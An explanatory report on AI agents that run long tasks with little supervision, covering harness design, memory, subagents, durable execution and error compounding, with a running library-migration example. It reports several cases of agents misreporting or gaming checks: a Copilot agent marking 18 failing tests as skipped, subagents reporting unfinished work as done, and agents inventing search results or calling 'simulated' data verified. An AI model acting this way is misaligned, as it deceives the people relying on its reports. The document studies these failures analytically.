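# Long tasks done by AI agents with little human supervision: what is in use and what is new

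## What counts as a long task and as less supervision

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code runner, a file editor or a web browser, in a loop to reach a goal. A chat assistant answers a question and waits, while an agent can open the relevant files, change them, run the tests, read the error messages and try again, for minutes or hours, before it hands anything back. Since 2025 companies have been giving agents longer jobs, many of them in software, and the people in charge have stopped approving many of the individual steps. "Longer" and "less supervised" can each mean several different things, and published figures often measure different ones.

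### The loop and its parts

For years people used the word "agent" so loosely that it was close to useless. In 2025 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, judged that engineers had more or less settled on defining an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

The model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, carries out the actions specified in its output, keeps the records and enforces permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the model and harness work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt with standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model processes the prompt and produces either a closing message or a tool call, which is a request for one specific action, such as listing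 the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call and appends the output to the prompt. The model then processes the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call.

A turn is everything between the user's message and the agent's closing message, and it can include a single tool call or hundreds. A session is the full record of messages and tool calls in one piece of work, and it may include many turns. Some researchers use "turn" for a single pass through the loop, so counts from different sources may not be comparable. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred. The analysis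 leaves out unattended runs, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

An agent is a model plus a harness, so a result reported for the model also depends on the harness. In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the same 203 software upgrades in four harnesses. It completed 100 in the best harness and 70 in the worst.

### Kinds of length

People call a task long for at least five reasons. It may be one that a skilled person would need a long time to do (its human-time length), or one that the agent works on for a long time by the clock (its runtime). It may take many steps, meaning passes through the loop, or many tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. Or it may have many outside effects, which are changes to something beyond the agent's own working area, such as a sent message or an altered customer record.

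*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a published run for which these measures give very different results. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up, and sent its question to somebody else. For the next 81 steps it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, and the agent copied nothing. Only two actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and anyone cleaning up afterwards would need to know only about those two.

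Step counts also rise when an agent does badly. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long log may reflect a demanding task or just many failed attempts. For that reason, they set no step threshold. They call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on keeping track of state, respecting dependencies or recovering from errors across many connected steps. Token counts are no better as a single measure. Runs of Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens even though each decision is simple.

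Of these figures, people most often confuse runtime and human-time length. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median Claude Code turn lasted around 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only about one turn in a thousand ran past 45 minutes. At about the same time, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The five hours measure the task's difficulty for a person, and the agent may need far less time. METR's estimate also comes from a setting where nobody is there to interrupt the agent, while a Claude Code turn ends whenever the user interrupts or the agent stops to ask something.

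Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable, but then takes them as a sign that people give agents less autonomy than the agents could handle. The comparison alone doesn't support that conclusion. The trend is better evidence. The longest turns nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and they grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. One would expect jumps if ability alone had driven the growth, so users' habits and improvements to the product probably contributed.

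*The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), distinguishes long-horizon tasks from two things they are also confused with: long context (how much text a model can take into account at once) and long-term memory (whether information survives from one step or session to another). An agent can get through a long task with a short context if its harness keeps summarising earlier work, and a model with a very long context may still retain nothing between sessions.

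Some work has no natural end. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes jobs that end when something is delivered, such as a tested patch, from responsibilities that stay open because other people must still approve the result or later events can reopen the work. An agent that checks for new bug reports every hour may run for months, even though each piece of work takes it ten minutes.

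### Where a person can supervise

A person can control an agent at seven points: setting the task, approving a plan, approving each action, interrupting, answering the agent's questions, reviewing the result, and auditing the records later. "Less supervision" can mean that some of these points disappear or that the person has shifted attention from one to another.

By default, Claude Code asks the user's permission for each action. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve, which removes these requests, in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share was above 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also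 take on harder tasks, which would need more correction under any style of supervision.

The agent starts some of these exchanges itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This kind of supervision depends on the agent asking at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not.

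In Anthropic's later study of 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for Claude Code users, sorts ways of working by whether the user hands over checking the work, deciding when to stop, deciding when to start, or finally the prompt itself. In the last case, a person can set the task once, and a schedule or an event then starts each run with nobody present.

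Researchers often reduce all this to a scale, a practice that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to a ten-level scale Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs every action. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs a permission. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off switch. The roles are useful shorthand, but a single label poorly describes a developer who approves no individual action and then reads every line of the result.

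### One migration, then and now

The example throughout is moving a company's codebase to a new major version of a library. A library is ready-made code that other programs use. A major version is a release that may break those programs because functions have new names or behave differently. Somebody has to find and rewrite all the code that uses the old version, then make sure that everything still works.

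Almeida, Xavier and Valente (2024), in *Automatic Library Migration Using Large Language Models*, describe the human work this took in the era of chat assistants. They used GPT-4 to move a small Python application from version 1 to version 2 of SQLAlchemy, a library that connects programs to databases. They first did the whole migration by hand to learn what it involved. They also worked out which extra packages the new version needed, rewrote the application's four tests, put the code into a prompt and ran what came back. The code did not run when the prompt contained only a bare instruction. When they added one example of migrated code, all four tests passed, although GPT-4 had converted only 13 of the 18 functions. When they added a step-by-step guide to the example, the program failed to run because of one wrong import, which a Python developer could fix by hand.

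A year later, *Using Copilot Agent Mode to Automate Library Migration* (Almeida, Xavier and Valente, 2025) tested an agent on the same upgrade in ten applications. The researchers had the agent write its own instructions file, sent one migration prompt per application and answered every request for help with "keep going". In the median application, the agent converted every use of the library, but only about 40% of the tests passed afterwards. In one application, it had marked 18 tests to be skipped, and they still failed when the researchers removed the marks. This agent, which ran on GPT-4o, was not good enough to do the upgrade with almost no supervision.

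Spotify now runs such migrations across thousands of software components. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) explains that an agent with a prompt replaced the hand-written script that edited the code, while the system for choosing repositories, opening pull requests (proposed changes that await review) and merging them stayed the same. The agent can also run builds to check its edits, according to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*, and a recent Java migration across the company's backend services took three days.

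| Step | With a chat model, 2024 | With agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the change | A developer writes a prompt and supplies the code | One engineer writes a prompt for all affected repositories |
| Find the affected code | The developer | Software older than the agent |
| Edit the code | The model rewrites what it receives; the developer puts it back | The agent, inside each repository |
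| Build, test and repair | The developer | The agent |
| Review and merge | The developer | A person, or a rule that merges changes it classes as safe |

Spotify compares hundreds of teams working for weeks or months with a single engineer working for a few days. This overstates the agent's contribution, because much of that saving came earlier. Scripts without AI had already cut migrations from nearly a year to under a week for 70% of the codebase, according to Briefly's *QCon London 2026*, a summary of a talk by two Spotify engineers. Over several years, the company has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes, the vast majority with no person involved. The agent can account for only a small part of them at the pace InfoQ (2026) reported in March, which was 1,000 merged changes every ten days. It contributes in the remaining 30% of the codebase, where the scripts couldn't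 handle unusual cases. One script, for updating Java dependencies, had grown past 20,000 lines.

Agents still fail often enough on hard upgrades that somebody has to check their work. *VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) tested one model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in three set-ups on upgrades that remove known security holes. The agents completed between 70% and 96% of the smaller upgrades and between 42% and 81% of the major-version ones. The best scores belong to a product of Snyk, the security company where the researchers work. Passing safety checks also does not guarantee that an upgrade will work. Luo and colleagues cite a September 2026 case in which an automated upgrade at Spotify passed the existing safety checks, then failed after release and affected users.

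The migration also shows that the length of a project is a poor guide to how long an agent runs. The three days of work across the company's services consisted of many separate sessions, many in parallel, so no single agent had to stay on course for three days.

### From 2023 to 2026

People tried running agents unsupervised well before agents could work that way reliably. In the spring of 2023, hobbyists released AutoGPT and BabyAGI, programs in which a language model set its own subtasks and worked through them without a person. They drew enormous attention, but mostly repeated themselves or lost track of the task. The coding agents of 2025 did narrower work inside a code repository, where tests could show whether a change had worked, and usually with a developer at the keyboard. OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex in April. Spotify began trying out agents for migrations in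 February, and by November its teams had merged more than 1,500 of the resulting changes.

In 2026, developers began leaving agents to work unattended. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes set-ups in which agents take work from a backlog or a schedule and people step in only when something fails. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) is a case study of migrating old Visual Basic programs to C#. People wrote the instructions and prepared the folders, and the agent then completed the migration in one pass, without intervention or later refinement.

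Some of the change since the chat assistants required no new ability. A schedule can start the same agent that a person used to start by hand, and auto-approve removes clicks without making the agent any better at the work. Other parts seem to require new ability, such as code changes that Spotify's engineers had never managed to script at a reasonable cost. Both kinds of change appear in the statistics as longer runs and fewer approvals, so those statistics cannot show how much is convenience and how much is new ability.

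## How an agent keeps working over many steps

Without changes, the basic agent loop cannot run for a week. Every pass adds text to the prompt until it no longer fits in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. The computer running the loop may restart halfway through. A job that lasts weeks also consists mostly of waiting for a reviewer, a supplier or the next bug report. Developers handle these problems by adding mechanisms to the harness, many of them borrowed from older software such as databases and payment systems.

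### When the context window fills up

The usual remedy for a full context window is compaction. The harness has the model summarise the work so far, then replaces the older messages in the prompt with the summary. This gives the agent room to work, but it loses whatever the summary leaves out. During a library migration, for instance, an agent may find in the first hour that one test was failing before anyone touched the code. If the summary omits this, the agent may later assume it caused the failure and spend a long time repairing code unrelated to the migration.

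A harness can also trim the prompt by deleting old tool output, or start a fresh context window with only a set of notes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes the company's hosted service for long-running agents, points out that the standard methods all involve irreversible choices about what to keep, when it is hard to know which details later steps will need. The service therefore keeps a complete log of the session outside the context window. Compaction still shortens what the model reads, but if the agent detects that something is missing, it can retrieve it from the log, for example by fetching the events just before a particular action.

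### Notes and memory

An agent can also save notes to a progress file before the information drops out of its context window. In a migration, the file might list the modules still to convert, the decisions made so far and the tests that fail for unrelated reasons. The agent updates the file as it works and reads it at the start of each new context window or session.

Choosing what to record is the hard part, because the agent does not yet know what it will need. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) presents several experiments on this, and a Chinese article, 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), recounts them in detail. In one, Claude models played the video game Pokémon Red with a folder for notes. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and had won one badge, the game's measure of progress. It kept a file for every battle, item and character,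 and the entries went out of date as the game moved on. At one point it began its fourth "main" memory folder, and over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine and did not move in the game. Claude Fable 5 had nine files and four badges. It left out anything the screen already showed, such as its position or money, and kept plans, routes and rules that it had tested. The difference in badges can't be attributed to the notes alone, because Fable 5 is also a far stronger model in other ways.

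A fairer test compares the same model with and without memory. In a database task from Continual Learning Bench, the agent answers a series of questions, each in a new session. After each answer, it learns the correct one and may write a note for later. Claude Opus 5.5 scored an average of 0.655 without memory and 0.838 with it, according to a Korean summary of the experiments, 박정환's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (2026). The older Opus 5 improved from 0.564 to about 0.82. Memory thus reduced the gap between the two models from about 0.09 to about 0.02, at least on questions that all concern the same database.

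Wrong notes can do more harm than missing ones. In another Pokémon run, Claude recorded a landmark building on the wrong side of a mountain. It concluded that it had already crossed the mountain, fell down a one-way slope to the earlier route three times, and never reached the next city. Notes that were once correct can also mislead an agent. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites an experiment in which researchers reversed facts that an agent had already stored. An agent that only added new notes scored 0.21, an agent with no memory scored 0.31, and an agent with a system that retired outdated notes scored 0.95.

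Several companies now have agents review their notes between sessions, a process they call "dreaming". Anthropic's version reads the existing notes and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new, tidied set and leaves the original intact, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn from their mistakes*. When the engineers ran it on the Pokémon folder with the misplaced building, Claude checked the note against the session log and corrected it. Claude then walked straight back to the mountain and reached the city. This single case doesn't show how often dreaming finds such errors.

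Dreaming can also turn many documents into a wiki, a set of linked pages that the agent writes for its own use. Anthropic tried this on about 350,000 files from a software company it had bought, using 128 sessions in which agents wrote and corrected pages. On 25 questions about the files, answers met 53% of the grading criteria with a search tool alone and 61% with both search and the wiki. The wiki helped most when an answer was scattered over several documents, and brought no clear gain when a single search could find the answer. In one legal task, Claude wrote a wiki 1.77 times as large as the documents it was meant to organise.

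Finally, the harness has to load the notes into the model's context. It can load some at the start of every session so the agent doesn't have to search for them, but those notes take up space each time, and any error in them affects every session. According to 机器之心, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which serves as an index to the rest.

### Subagents

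A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of the work in its own context window. The main agent writes a brief, and the subagent does the reading and experimenting and returns only a short report. This keeps the detail out of the main agent's context window and lets several subagents work at once. However, the main agent may leave a known constraint out of the brief, and the subagent may report unfinished work as done.

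Merging the results also causes problems. In one of Anthropic's memory experiments, several agents read a batch of contracts from a simulated company acquisition and wrote the terms into a shared table. They overwrote one another's entries, and a legal brief based on the table covered only 41 of the 57 facts on the grading list. Claude then reviewed the failures and rewrote the instructions to give each contract its own page, written by a single agent that quoted the terms word for word. Coverage improved with the new instructions.

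Databases have long handled the same conflict with version checks. An agent submits its change along with the version of the file it read. If another agent has changed the file since, the system rejects the edit and the agent tries again. Anthropic uses this method for shared memory, according to the website AI Learning. It prevents lost edits, but edits to different files can still contradict each other. In a migration, one subagent may rename a function while another, working in a different file, writes code that calls it by its old name. Both edits pass the version check, and the program breaks. Somebody still has to build and test the merged code. Spotify's migrations mostly avoid the problem because each agent works in a separate repository.

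### Tests, checkpoints and rollback

Tests give the agent information that it did not produce itself. This matters because, as Chen and colleagues stress in their survey, asking a model to review its own reasoning does not reliably improve that reasoning. But a test suite covers only what somebody thought to test, and an agent can get past it without doing the work, as the Copilot agent did when it marked 18 tests to be skipped.

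An agent needs checkpoints, which are saved states it can return to if an approach fails. For code, a checkpoint can be an ordinary commit in version control, the system programmers use to store successive versions of their files. Some services save the whole machine. *Always-on assistants that are asleep most of the day* (Baeke, 2026) describes personal assistants that run in small virtual machines on Microsoft's cloud. When a machine stops, the platform saves its disk, or its disk and working memory, so a half-finished spreadsheet or an installed program is still there when the machine starts again.

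Rollback restores only what the checkpoint contains. Restoring yesterday's copy of the code does not withdraw an email the agent sent this morning, and the restored agent may have no record of sending it. Restate, which sells workflow software and so has an interest in the claim, argues that the checkpoints in agent toolkits therefore fall short of what businesses already expect for payments and orders. The gap is real, though, and durable execution is meant to fill it.

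### Durable execution

Durable execution lets a program continue from where it stopped after a crash. The software records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, it reruns the program from the beginning to rebuild its state, but supplies the recorded result of each completed step instead of repeating the action. The idea is older than language models, and Ronacher (2025), a programmer who built a small system of this kind on an ordinary database, remarks that agents bring back some of the "historic challenges" of durable execution.

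*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a factory. The agent gets quotes from suppliers, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the delivery. If the computer restarts in the second week, the program starts over, but it reads the quotes, the approval and the order number from a saved record and within moments is waiting for the delivery again. The harness must also record the model's replies. A model can give a different answer to the same prompt, so without the record the restarted agent might choose another supplier and place a second order.

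An agent can still crash after carrying out an action but before recording it. *Durable Agents with Temporal* gives the example of an agent that creates a support ticket and crashes before storing the ticket's number. When the program restarts, it finds no record of the ticket and creates another. The damage can be greater with a plain job queue. Such queues are typically designed to deliver each job at least once, so they deliver it again if the program handling it crashes. *Durable Agents* (2026) explains that the agent then restarts the whole job, and if its seventh step was a refund, the customer may be refunded twice.

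Engineers usually prevent this with an idempotency key, a unique label that the program sends with the request. If the same key arrives again, the receiving service returns the first result and does nothing further. The key has to stay the same across retries. If the harness derives it from the text of the request, and the model words the retry differently, the service will treat the retry as a new request. It is safer to tie the key to the recorded step. Some outside services do not accept these keys, so the agent has to look for an existing ticket before it creates one.

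Temporal, a widely used system for durable execution, limits how many events it records for one run. Airbyte, a data company, notes that long model replies can reach this limit quickly. The program then has to start a new run without the old history. Updates to the program are another difficulty, because the new version's steps may differ from those already recorded. Engineers therefore number each version so that a run can finish under the code it started with.

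The record may be out of date by the time the agent resumes. If the manager approved a price on Monday and the supplier raised it by Thursday, the record will still show the old price as approved. Prakash also mentions suppliers who ask a question or never answer, and the agent has to handle each case. In a migration, a pull request may wait four days for a reviewer while colleagues change the same files. Before continuing, the agent needs to recheck whatever its next action depends on, such as the current price or the state of the code.

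Where the harness keeps its records affects whether a session survives a failure. In the first version of Anthropic's hosted service, the session log, the harness and the agent's working files shared one container, a sealed-off environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. The engineers then separated the three. Now, if the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. If the container with the working files fails, the model receives an error message, as it would from any failed tool, and can request a replacement. The typical delay before the model's first output also fell by about 60%, because a session no longer waits for a container it may never need.

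### Agents that are mostly asleep

An agent that can stop and resume safely doesn't have to run all the time. Anthropic's guide *Building always-on agents* (November 2026) explains that agents sold as "always on" spend most of their time asleep, with no model running and no tokens used. An event wakes the agent, which works for a while, saves what it will need later and goes back to sleep. The guide calls each stretch of work a run. It names five parts that surround the ordinary agent loop: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

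Events can come from many places, such as a user's message, a schedule or another company's software. Each source adds its events to the inbox, which is a stored list, and a separate program, the worker, takes events from the list and starts the runs. If each source started the agent directly, two events arriving together could set off competing runs, and a crash could lose an event.

Suppose a company has such an agent look after the libraries in its code. One event might then pass through the whole cycle as follows:

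1. A new version of a library comes out. The website that publishes it sends an automatic notice, and a small program writes the notice into the inbox. If the same notice arrives twice, its identification number gives the copy away and the inbox discards it.
2. The worker picks up the event and marks it as in progress. Had the worker crashed first, the event would still be on the list.
3. The harness starts a session. It puts the event into the prompt along with notes from earlier runs, one of which says that the payments team accepts no changes in the last week of the month.
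4. The agent loop runs. The agent updates the code, runs the tests, repairs what broke and opens a pull request. Its permissions allow this but do not allow it to merge the change.
5. The agent records what it did and sets a timer for the next morning. It also places a message to the responsible developer in the outbox, from which another program sends it. If sending fails, the message is still there for another attempt.
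6. The agent goes to sleep. The next morning the timer adds a new event to the inbox, and the agent wakes to see whether anyone has reviewed the pull request.

The timer that wakes a sleeping program must not depend on that program. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide to the company's own platform, warns that timers and variables in a program's working memory disappear when the platform shuts the program down, but stored schedules and data survive. Such a system can be small. Baeke built one alone, and a screenshot of its overview page shows three assistants. Each is awake for only a few minutes a day.

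Anthropic attributes the renewed interest in such agents to newer models that judge better when to check in with the user and cost less to run. The company, which sells both models, reports that Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long coding tasks. The cost argument still makes sense, because an agent that wakes fifty times a day will often find nothing to do, and those checks have to be cheap.

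A few developers have tried agents that run continuously instead of sleeping. Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) introduces an experimental harness in which the agent never stops generating text. Messages from people join its stream of thoughts, and the agent decides whether to answer. On its first day in use, the agent sent a staff member an unrequested list of eight abandoned pieces of code, then wrote again ten minutes later to correct the count. The developers recommend a spending limit because the agent runs around the clock. They also found that it is bad at keeping secrets, because everyone's conversations end up in the same stream.

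### The same model in a different harness

How much does all this machinery add? Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, tested one design while keeping the model fixed. They start from two weaknesses of ordinary harnesses: the agent has to keep track of the whole job in the same crowded context window in which it does the work, and it decides for itself when a step is finished. Their harness divides these duties among three agents that run on the same model:

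- The manager keeps a written record of what the task requires, what exists so far and what remains. It cannot see or touch the computer. In each round it chooses one small piece of work and says how to tell when it is finished.
- The executor does that piece in a fresh context window and writes a report. The harness then discards everything else from its session.
- The auditor inspects the result with tools that can read but not change anything. It sees the executor's report but none of the executor's reasoning, and it has to find its own evidence.

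The manager marks a piece of work as complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it, even if the executor reports that it is done. The researchers, who work at Alibaba, ran the harness on top of Claude Code, mostly with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus model.

| Test | Model | Tasks completed without the new harness | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (work across several programs) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
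| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (desktop work) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, a subset | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0% | 34.3% |

On WeaveBench, the number of completed tasks rose from 59 to 92 out of 114, with gains in all eight subject areas. On OSWorld it tripled, but only from three to nine out of 108, so the harness did not make up for what the model could not do. The comparison also changes several things at once: it adds a separate record, fresh context windows, an independent check, and the extra computation used by the manager and auditor. Some of the gain may come from the extra computation alone.

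Ma and colleagues also point out that their WeaveBench score is nearly double the best official result, 41.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. That comparison means little because their agents had full administrator rights on the test machine, while the official runs used a normal account. Qwen scored ten points above the official result even without the new harness, so the looser conditions may have helped a good deal.

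The official WeaveBench results also show that Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each did best in their own maker's harness and worst in the rival's. Opus 4.7 completed 41.2% of the tasks in Claude Code and 13.2% in OpenAI's Codex, while GPT-5.5 completed 35.1% in Codex and 14.9% in Claude Code. A likely reason is that companies develop their models and harnesses together, so each model is adapted to particular tools. No harness is best for every model, and a model's score in an unfamiliar harness may understate what it can do.

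### What needs a better model

Much of the machinery is ordinary software engineering, but most parts also leave something to the model's judgment.

| Part | Ordinary software | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | Starting it in time, storing the full log | Choosing what the summary keeps |
| Notes | Storing and loading files | Recording what will be useful, checking it, reading it later |
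| Subagents | Running them in parallel, preventing overwrites | Dividing the task, writing a complete brief |
| Tests and checkpoints | Running tests, saving and restoring files | Finding the cause of a failure, knowing when to go back |
| Durable execution | Nearly all of it | Noticing that a plan is out of date |
| Always-on cycle | Inbox, timers, outbox, enforcing permissions | Deciding whether an event needs action, or a person |

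The database experiment shows how much the last column can matter, since the engineers kept the memory folder and changed only the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled its folder with untested guesses about why answers had been wrong. Opus 4.7 began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to turn a mistake into a tested rule that it could use on later questions. Before answering, Sonnet 4.6 read its notes less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 read them nine times out of ten without a reminder.

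Harness builders can make up for some of these weaknesses. When the engineers told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and test its guesses, its score almost doubled. Similar instructions can hold back a stronger model. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of having a memory when they were told to record only failures. Other fixes become unnecessary as models improve. Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early when the context window was nearly full, so Anthropic's engineers had the harness start a fresh window. Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the fix no longer had any effect. Better models will still need logs, inboxes and idempotency keys, because no model can recover a log that nobody stored.

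Models have improved partly through training on long tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. One reward at the end is often enough for a short task, but it gives little guidance after 300 actions. If a code migration fails because of one wrong import, a simple end-of-task reward also penalises the 299 sensible steps. Chen and colleagues find that researchers respond by providing more frequent signals, training separate models to score intermediate steps or estimating how much each action contributed to the outcome.

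Those methods require somebody to define what progress looks like partway through a task. Tests of agents increasingly score intermediate steps too, and Chen and colleagues warn that training and testing may rest on the same assumptions about progress. If so, a model could score better in both training and testing without finishing more tasks. They also say it is unclear how much of an agent's ability on long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness. The Claude experiments cannot show how much training on long tasks contributes, because they compare finished models that differ in many other ways.

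## How errors build up in long runs

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most of its long tasks. If a run needs n steps, and each one succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, the whole run succeeds with probability pⁿ. For 100 steps, that is 37% at p = 0.99 and 90% at p = 0.999. A user would hardly notice the difference between 99% and 99.9% in a short chat, but over 100 steps it more than doubles the chance of finishing.

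Fixing errors during a run can help an agent as much as making fewer of them. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps, and a test suite catches 90% of the errors in time for the agent to fix them. Only one step in 1,000 then leaves an error behind, so the agent completes the task as often as one that has no tests but gets 99.9% of its steps right. In general, if the agent and its checker together remove a share c of the errors, an error rate of e is effectively reduced to e × (1 − c). In a library migration, where the application often has tests already, improving the checker may be easier than finding a better model.

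This calculation overstates how well checkers work. A real test suite misses the same kinds of errors every time, rather than a random 10%, and some repairs break something else.

### Counting in human time

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) measured task length by the time a person would need rather than by the number of steps, because steps differ in size. Ord assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. The agent's chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, just as a radioactive substance halves over each half-life. If H is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/H).

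Setting this chance to 0.8 and solving for t gives t/H = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours could do tasks of 3.2 hours with 80% reliability, but only tasks of under nine minutes with 99% reliability. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes one day's work half the time will complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

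The model assumes that a task is a chain of subtasks and that the agent must succeed at every one. It also assumes that failures are independent and that an hour of one task is as risky as an hour of any other. The fit was rough, but Ord took it as a sign that agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered the ratio of 0.25 to be within the noise of the model's prediction.

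Hamilton (2026) then fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the error rate change during a task, and found that it falls for every model. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the correction in February 2026. The new curve has one more parameter, k, and the chance of success becomes 0.5^((t/H)^k). With k = 1 the error rate is constant, and with a lower k it declines. Ord puts k at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people, although Hamilton's estimates for leading models run up to 0.9. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the two versions give:

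| | Constant error rate (k = 1) | Falling error rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Chance of completing a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |

Agents thus do better on very long tasks than Ord first thought, and worse on short ones. The 31-second figure is too uncertain to plan around, because the curve METR uses fits the data about equally well and gives a 99% horizon roughly twenty times as long as Hamilton's. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 easy tasks to tell the two curves apart.

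A falling error rate may also come from differences between tasks rather than from agents improving as they work. If some tasks are harder per hour than others, agents fail the hard ones early, and the agents still running are mostly on easy ones. Ord pointed out in 2025 that such a mixture would produce the same curve even if the error rate were constant within each task.

### Where errors enter

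The formulas cannot show what goes wrong in a run, or when. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents share the work. Eighty-eight of the runs came from a public collection of question-answering runs, and most of the others were programming jobs. Claude read each run in full and recorded the earliest error that led to the failure, anything in the run that contradicted it, and the controls that could have caught it.

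The errors typically entered 18% of the way through a run, and the failure showed after another 67% of it. In 34 runs the error entered while an agent was carrying out a step, and in 24 while it was planning. In 13 it was there before the work began, usually because a managing agent had passed on a garbled version of the task. The error nearly always appeared first in the agents' own understanding of the task, such as a plan or a list of supposed facts. In 40 runs, agents had adequate information but made a wrong decision. In 25 they made something up, such as the result of a search they had never done.

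In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed an error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

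Wang and colleagues also judged which controls would have reached each error:

| Control | Errors within reach, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 70 |
| A task description with limits, fixed at the start | 64 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 |
| A rule that ends stalled runs | 38 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 |
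| Human review | 31 |
| Tests | 20 |

Restoring the agent to a point just before the error would have been enough to recover in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, which the restored agent would have followed again.

The table's rankings are guesses, because nobody reran the agents with these controls in place. The annotation is also uncertain. In 59% of the question-answering runs, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the step that human labellers had marked as decisive, though Claude and the labellers were answering slightly different questions. Some failures were not the agents' fault. One system contributed 58 runs to the full collection. In 26 of them, a model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those 26 the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

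The finding that no response worked is also partly a result of the sample. Runs in which a repair worked probably succeeded, so a collection of failures would leave them out. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined both successful and failed runs, 1,794 in all, of command-line tasks by seven models, mostly from 2025. It found that agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs. In 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones, agents responded to an error signal while recovery was still possible. Successful repairs took a median of five steps and failed ones twelve, so a long repair attempt is a warning sign.

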